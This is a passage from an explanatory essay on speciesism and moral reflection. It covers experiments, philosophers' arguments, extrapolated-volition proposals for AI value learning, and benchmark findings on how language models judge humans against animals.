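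Having a vegetarian teacher made little difference, which suggests that students were not simply copying their teachers. But opinions predicted purchases only weakly. In the first experiment, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and the share of purchases containing it was −.13. Many students may have bought a little less meat for reasons other than a change of mind, such as disgust or hearing that a classmate was vegetarian. Almost no students became vegetarian. The first experiment also included $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10 percent of the students who used them chose a meal without meat, whichever topic they had studied.

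Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the effect lasted at least several weeks, but it may not last much longer. They describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Reasons about animals might have a longer-lasting effect than reasons about the climate, but nobody has tested this.

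These experiments also provide little evidence about whether students stopped putting humans first, because students could accept Rachels's argument while valuing animals far less than humans. He argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering it causes. A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, or 1,000 hours. Someone who believes it suffers for half that time, and counts its pain at a hundredth of a human's, would still weigh each chicken's suffering as equal to five hours of human pain. She could consistently give up chicken and save one human over 100 dogs.

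Moral arguments also don't always push people in the intended direction. Students who read Singer on charity said they were less inclined to avoid spending a lot on luxuries than students who had read about meat (*d* = −0.25). They may have resented the argument, or understood better than the others how much it would require them to give up.

### Do philosophers show where reflection leads?

Moral philosophers have thought about these questions for years, so their opinions might show where long reflection leads. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, philosophers who write about eating animals widely, though not unanimously, agree that the typical North American should generally eat less factory-farmed meat. An earlier survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad.

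But the philosophers reported eating meat about as often as the other professors did. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found that ethicists behaved no better on many other measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and returning library books. One explanation is that people mostly behave like those around them, whatever their theories. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested another, that if philosophy was going to change how professors behave, it did so while they were still students.

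The gap between what ethicists say and what they do makes their opinions harder to interpret. An ethicist who eats meat but says it is wrong may sincerely believe this and lack the will to stop, like many smokers who think they should quit. Or she may have learned which conclusion her colleagues respect. Reflection has changed her values in the first case, but it may have changed only what she says in the second.

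Philosophers who write about animals are also self-selected, since students who already worry about animals are more likely to take courses, write theses and publish on the subject. In the first Riverside experiment, more than half of the graduate students who led the discussions were vegetarian, while Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that only about 4 percent of students in such introductory courses are. A single class converted almost nobody, so years of philosophy probably have a much larger effect, and the graduate students were probably also different to begin with. Nobody has followed the same people from their first philosophy class to a doctorate to measure how much each factor contributes.

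Some of the agreement seems to come from the arguments. The Riverside students had not chosen to study the ethics of eating meat, and their opinions moved towards the philosophers' after one reading and a discussion. The reading gave only one side, though their teachers raised objections in class. A fairer test would also assign Cohen, who defended using animals in research.

People can also agree about factory farming without agreeing about speciesism. Cohen and Williams still defended favouring humans after years of reflection, while Singer and Horta reject favouring them because of species alone. If professional philosophers are a guide, long reflection turns many people against the way farms treat animals but doesn't bring them to agree on whether species matters in itself.

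### A minute and a half of thought

Ordinary people became more speciesist when they reasoned in the experiments on emotion and reason, but this does not necessarily conflict with the philosophers, because the two kinds of reasoning are hardly comparable. Caviola and Capraro paid participants in their first two experiments 18 cents, in line with the American minimum wage. At $7.25 an hour, that corresponds to about a minute and a half, including the time to read the instructions.

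In that time people can consult the beliefs they already have, but they can do little to examine them. Someone who looks for a reason to save a dog before a pig may notice that she doesn't have one, so her preference weakens. Someone who looks for a reason to save a human before a chimpanzee finds one at once, perhaps that people come first, and nothing in the task makes him doubt it. Similarly, if a researcher in 1800 had asked passers-by to reason for a minute about whether women should vote, most would probably have repeated the usual arguments against it.

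The American result is therefore better evidence about what adults believe now than about what they would believe after learning more. It does count against the idea that the preference for humans is a gut reaction that people abandon as soon as they stop to think. Adults seem to hold this preference as a principle, which would fit the view that they learned it as a rule. But people can also arrive at a principle by trying to make sense of an inherited feeling.

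Finding out people's extrapolated values would require far more than this. People would have to learn what animals' lives are like, hear the best arguments on both sides and have months to reconsider, ideally among others who disagree with them. Caviola and Capraro suggest testing whether moral arguments against speciesism reduce it, which would be a start. The Riverside classes came closest, but they lasted 50 minutes, and their questionnaires covered meat, not whether humans matter more.

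More time to reflect would not necessarily make people more impartial. Someone who eats meat every day has a reason to want humans to matter much more than animals, and the longer he thinks, the more arguments he can find for that view. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that people often use moral reasoning to justify conclusions they have already reached. This kind of reflection would make people better at defending their preference for humans without testing it, and it could look much like careful thought.

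## Would extrapolated human values still count animals for less?

No experiment has given people the months of learning and argument that might reveal their extrapolated values. The most detailed proposal for working out these values comes from research on what a very powerful AI should do on people's behalf. Such an AI would presumably keep factory farms running if it followed people's present wishes, but might close them if it followed their extrapolated values.

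### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew better.

He proposes that a powerful AI should do the same for everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were the kind of people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means here. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong and clear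 one held by 10 percent.

The prediction of people's extrapolated wishes starts from the humans now alive, so it doesn't include animals' own wishes. People's extrapolated wishes could still protect animals, and could even choose to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in a later round. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people might one day find as horrifying as they now find slavery. He did not say that they would, and he thought that guessing at the outcome distracted people from the harder job of building a safe AI.

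### Should animals have a vote?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, gives three reasons not to start the prediction from all mammals. First, people might be wrong to think mammals matter, and including them would make the mistake permanent. If mammals do matter, better-informed people will notice and protect them anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as ruling over other animals that suffer. Third, including mammals may seem unfair to people who don't care about them. Someone who cares about animals can use part of her own influence to protect them, but others may object if she gets that protection without using any.

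The entry concedes that the replies about error and terrible wishes would also justify leaving out most of humanity. The AI's builders could extrapolate only themselves, trust their wiser selves to care about everyone else, and avoid whatever strangers might turn out to want. The case for excluding animals therefore depends mostly on the point about fairness and on animals' inability to get angry at being left out. Babies and remote tribes who have never heard of AI cannot protest either, yet the entry includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, a reason that also applies to pigs.

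In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), the philosopher Adrià Moret proposes starting from the values of all sentient beings, not just humans. He asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only men's values. After enough reflection, men might want it to treat women as equals, but hardly anyone would accept that gamble if the AI could include women from the start. Moret thinks the gamble is worse for animals, because people care less about beings unlike themselves and already cause farm animals immense suffering for small benefits. He particularly fears that an AI will spread wild animals to other planets, or create digital minds that can suffer, on behalf of people who care little about that suffering.

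His version would also include future beings, but only once they exist. If the AI counted the beings it expected to create, it could create huge numbers of digital minds with simple wishes, satisfy those wishes, and ignore everyone else.

Predators pose a problem, since an extrapolated wolf might want to go on killing deer. Moret answers that the deer would have a say too, and that a victim's wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest wish any being can have. The wolves' wish is therefore unlikely to prevail. It is less clear what an extrapolated deer or squirrel would be. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated values either, so the AI would have to model a more capable mind for humans and animals alike. But Fred would agree if someone explained why he should have asked for box B, whereas a squirrel couldn't understand any such explanation, and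 one that understood moral philosophy might have little in common with the original. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about human babies, whose minds at six months contain no plan to become adults. Counting an animal's interest in avoiding pain, without guessing what it would think after reflection, would remove much of this difficulty.

The proposal may look undemocratic, because most people would probably vote against giving animals equal standing. Moret replies that democracy should include everyone whom a decision affects, and that past societies would have excluded many powerless humans if they had asked only the people in charge. This is a convincing argument about who deserves a say, but Moret acknowledges that insisting on animals' inclusion could provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off. He also worries about near misses, such as an AI built to value digital minds that creates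 many of them but fails to detect their suffering. *Moral value for sentient animals alas not yet* argues that a system giving moral weight to every sentient animal would be incredibly hard to build and put into practice. Moret concludes only that there are strong reasons for including animals, not that trying to do so would be best overall.

### One pig and its three discounts

If the prediction starts from humans alone, what happens to animals depends on what happens to each part of the discount that people apply to them. Suppose a woman counts a pig as 1/100 of a human. She believes, wrongly in this example, that pigs suffer only a quarter as much as humans. She also cuts a pig's weight to a fifth because of its lower cognitive capacity, and to a fifth again because it is not human. Together, the three factors give 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/100.

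| What she changes | Suffering | Cognitive capacity | Species | Weight of a pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/100 |
| Corrects her belief about suffering | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/25 |
| Also drops the species factor | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Also drops the capacity factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Better information alone makes her count the pig four times as much as before, but still far less than a human. Any further increase depends on whether she changes her values. Only discounting the pig because of its species is speciesist, so someone who counted a pig as 1/5 of a human purely because of its mind would not be speciesist.

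Multiplying the factors is an assumption. Suppose instead that the considerations subtract from a starting weight of 1, the mistaken belief by 0.39 and the other two by 0.30 each. The pig again counts as 0.01, but correcting the belief now raises it to 0.40, ten times the 1/25 in the table. The factors may also depend on one another. Americans in the chimpanzee experiments cared less about intelligence when choosing between two humans than between two chimpanzees, so part of what looks like a capacity factor may be a species factor. Finally, some people follow a rule that any human comes before any number of pigs. This gives the pig a weight of zero in that choice, and multiplying by the corrected factors leaves it at zero.

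The capacity factor may also apply only to some harms. A mind that makes plans has more to lose by dying, but it is hard to see why planning ability should make the same pain matter five times as much. After reflection, the woman might count a pig's death as 1/5 as bad as a human's but the same pain as equally bad in both.

### Why the discount might shrink

Reflection might remove the species factor by exposing where it came from. In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet compares the belief that humans matter more to a belief produced by a pill. If you learn that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because you swallowed a pill that causes that belief, you should stop relying on it until you find other evidence. A debunking argument like this is meant to show that people hold a belief because of something unrelated to whether it is true.

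The pill here is the discomfort of the meat paradox, which people can relieve by deciding that animals matter less. Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online studies. In one, some meat-eaters read an ethical argument for vegetarianism and others read that vegetarian diets are healthy. All then rated statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals". In all three studies, meat-eaters who had just faced the ethical problem agreed more strongly with the speciesist statements than those who had not.

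Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, offer a simpler explanation, that people are already speciesist and discomfort only strengthens the belief. Jaquet anticipated this objection. He replies that meat-eaters in the comparison group also live with the conflict every day, so their speciesism may come from the same source, and that the 81 vegetarians in the studies tended to disagree with the statements. But people who believe less in human superiority may be more likely to become vegetarian. Across the studies, the correlation between how often people ate meat and how speciesist they were was only .17, so meat-eating accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in speciesism. Most Americans also put one human before 100 dogs, though they don't eat dogs. Discomfort about meat probably explains some of the belief's strength, but not most of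 it. Jaquet has a separate debunking argument based on tribalism, which would explain the result about dogs better but depends on a disputed claim about evolution.

Jaquet's argument fits Yudkowsky's method closely. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants Steve dead out of hatred but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. An AI extrapolating Fred's values would set the wish aside, because Fred would disown it if he saw his motives. A meat-eater who saw that she ranks pigs low mainly because she likes bacon might disown that ranking too.

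Counting animals for less may also be inconsistent with people's other beliefs. Most people think that merely biological differences, such as skin colour, do not affect how much someone's suffering matters. Jaquet argues that species is another such difference, because some humans have no greater mental abilities than some animals. Intelligence cannot be people's whole reason for favouring humans either, since most would save an impaired human over an equally able chimpanzee. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, Jaquet adds that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature, so if intelligence is what matters, it justifies favouring the intelligent, whatever their species.

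Someone who notices the conflict can resolve it either by no longer favouring humans or by deciding that species is the one biological difference that matters. Singer's best-known argument for the first option appeals to the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration. Shelly Kagan objects that the principle either has counterexamples or already assumes that species is irrelevant. One possible counterexample is that many people would give a murderer's comfort less weight than his victim's, although both want to be comfortable. According to Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Singer defends the principle against the counterexamples. Other philosophers hold that the intuition in favour of humans is more certain than any premise used against it. *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism* (Jaquet 2023) rejects this defence.

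Motives can also stop people from applying a principle they accept. Jaquet cites an experiment by Piazza and Loughnan in which people learned that either pigs or tapirs were intelligent. Participants gave the tapirs higher moral standing but did not do the same for pigs, although they agreed in general that intelligence matters. An AI that corrected such lapses would raise pigs' moral standing without changing anyone's principles.

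### Why the discount might stay

Debunking works best on beliefs that are supposed to match some fact. A father who learns that natural selection produced his love for his daughter has no reason to love her less, because his love isn't based on a belief that she is better than other children. If the preference for humans is a similar attachment, learning its origin may not weaken it.

Bernard Williams defended something close to this in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". In a summary quoted by the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that critics who compare the preference to racism rest their case on "a deep misconception" and project human attitudes onto the universe. The universe has no point of view from which humans could be more important than pigs or equally important. People value things as humans, and being human can be one of the things they value. *Gorgons Visit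 Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, imagines an attack by aliens who are cleverer than people and says the only question left at that point is one Williams asked, "Which side are you on?"

Williams also had doubts about unlimited moral improvement. He warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred" when people want to justify every part of humanity's hold on the world. This objection applies to extrapolation itself as well as to one of its possible results. If people became so impartial that they no longer cared especially about humans, Williams might say they had lost something, while Singer would say they had corrected a mistake.

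Critics reply that loyalty does not justify itself. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, observes that people who side with animals are also judging from a human point of view. Rejecting the universe's point of view therefore favours neither side, and the question is which loyalties are acceptable. A white person in a segregated town could also have asked "Which side are you on?" *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, takes up this objection and another from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, that species membership is arbitrary. Williams's position is hard to refute, but it gives little reason to expect other people's loyalty to survive reflection. Many people who grew up with racial loyalties have given them up without coming to hate themselves.

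Loyalty is also a better reason for helping one's own than for harming others, so people who stayed loyal to humans after reflection could still close factory farms. Even in rescues, the result would depend on whether the AI should share that loyalty. In the experiments with invented extraterrestrials, most participants wanted a human rescuer to put humans first but wanted an outsider to flip a coin. People may want a powerful AI to share their loyalty if they see it as their representative, but may not if they see it as a judge.

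Kagan's personism would preserve much of the discount on animals without relying on loyalty or species. It holds that persons matter more than other beings because they are rational and aware of themselves over time. Kagan suggests that it may also matter whether a being could have been a person, which would cover severely impaired humans. An impaired man could have been a person if his brain had developed differently, while a pig could not. In the invented example, a personist would drop the species factor and keep the capacity factor, perhaps making it steeper.

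The weakest part of personism is its appeal to what someone could have been, because it is not obvious why an ability that a man never had and never will have should make his pain matter more. Personism also doesn't match most people's current views. It implies that a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence should count equally, but most people in the chimpanzee experiments still saved the human. Jaquet (2025) argues that Kagan's doubt about whether most people are speciesist leads to implausible predictions of this sort. People could still come to accept personism after reflection, and it may be one of the views they are more likely to settle on, because it offers a compromise to those who feel that humans matter more but are embarrassed to say that species is the reason.

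### The same facts in a different order

The woman who counts a pig as 1/100 of a human might reflect in either of two orders. Suppose she first learns how much pigs suffer. The pig now counts as 1/25, her daily bacon starts to trouble her, and she relieves the discomfort by deciding that species matters more than she had thought. If she lowers the species factor from 1/5 to 1/20, the pig is back at 1/100. Now suppose she first thinks about impaired humans and drops the species factor. The pig counts as 1/20, and she can keep eating bacon without much discomfort because she still believes that pigs hardly suffer. When she later learns how much they suffer, the pig rises to 1/5. She meets the same facts and arguments in both cases, but the final weights differ by a factor of 20.

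The first path resembles what happened to meat-eaters in the studies by Jaquet and Cova. An AI could try to prevent it by imagining that the woman had good food without animals, so that she had nothing to defend. But someone who thinks eating animals is part of a good life might say that this rigs the result. Yudkowsky recognises that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation may lead to different values, each satisfactory by its own standard. He accepts this as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That is less reassuring for pigs, since the choice of definition may decide whether anyone counts them.

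Children raise a similar problem. They are among the people now alive, and in the boat dilemmas young American children barely favoured one human over one dog. To extrapolate a six-year-old's values, the AI would have to decide how she grows up. She will probably come to put humans first if growing up among adults who eat animals counts as learning, but her early attitude might last if that upbringing counts as an influence she would reject on reflection. Yudkowsky would let people's extrapolated wishes determine which social influences to include, but those wishes would come mostly from adults.

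The answer also depends on how people's values are combined. Imagine that after reflection 90 people in 100 count a pig as 1/25 of a human and the other ten count it equally. The median weight is 1/25, while the average is about 1/7 (0.9 × 1/25 + 0.1 × 1). Arbital suggests that strong objections from some people could protect animals even if most people remained indifferent. If a powerful AI provided everything else, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to stop it.

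This is a reasonable hope for ending factory farms, but a weaker one for helping wild animals, because that might require everyone to give up land or resources, and indifferent people would have more reason to object. Rules that give strong feelings extra influence can also help the wrong people. According to a 2023 note in the entry, one version of the rules would let a small group that sincerely wanted others to suffer demand most of the world's resources in exchange for restraint. Giving animals their own say, as Moret proposes, would make them less dependent on a sympathetic minority. But people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, several times the number of living humans, so with equal votes the extrapolated wishes of chickens could largely determine the future. Moret has suggested scaling each being's influence partly by how likely it is to be sentient, which would reduce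 insects' influence more than chickens'.

### What language models trained on human text say

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including the work of Singer and Williams, and can discuss arguments at length. Their answers may still be a poor guide to what better-informed people would think. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) predicted that models would reproduce the stereotypes and euphemisms about animals in the text they learned from.

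In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models whether each statement in a benchmark of 1,003 was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. One statement was a user's remark that he loves his new pigskin jacket. On average the models called 86 percent of the statements speciesist, but only 34 percent wrong. They condemned fur (49 percent) more often than meat (28 percent), much as Western customs do. The researchers treat the gap between the two judgments as a moral failing. But a model might have recognised a remark about a jacket as speciesist and thought it too trivial to condemn, and anyone who thinks speciesism is sometimes justified would expect a gap.

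The researchers also gave seven models the questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists use with people. Six of the seven scored well below the human average on the Speciesism Scale. In the boat dilemmas, however, all seven favoured humans more strongly than American adults did, and nearly always saved one human over 100 animals. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal cognitive capacity, all seven were indifferent between them, and when the chimpanzee had more, five preferred it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to cognitive capacity than to species. In the pig example, that would mean a species factor of about 1 and a very steep capacity factor, which is closer to personism than to most adults' answers.

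Other answers fit this interpretation badly. When asked to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, four models complied about 59 percent of the time on average, but they refused 95 percent of the time when the animals were cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs and dogs have similar mental abilities, so the models were following custom. The chimpanzee dilemmas stated each individual's abilities, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have led the models to give those abilities more weight.

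None of this is extrapolation. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would model individual people and predict how each would change with more knowledge and time. A language model learns which words usually come next, so it picks up people's mistakes along with their insights. Companies then train it further to give answers that users and raters approve of, which can make it sound less prejudiced without anyone having reconsidered their values. The psychologists' questionnaires were probably also in the models' training text, as Jotautaitė and colleagues point out, and the models may have learned which answers look enlightened. They may also act differently from how they answer. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind do not measure what models do when given tools.

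Successive models did not move in a common direction, as one would at least expect if more capable models were closer to what people would think after long reflection. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude condemned 30, 19 and 21 percent of the statements. Google's Gemini models condemned about six percentage points fewer with each version, while DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned more than its ordinary chat model. These differences probably reflect how each company trained its models more than where human values would lead.
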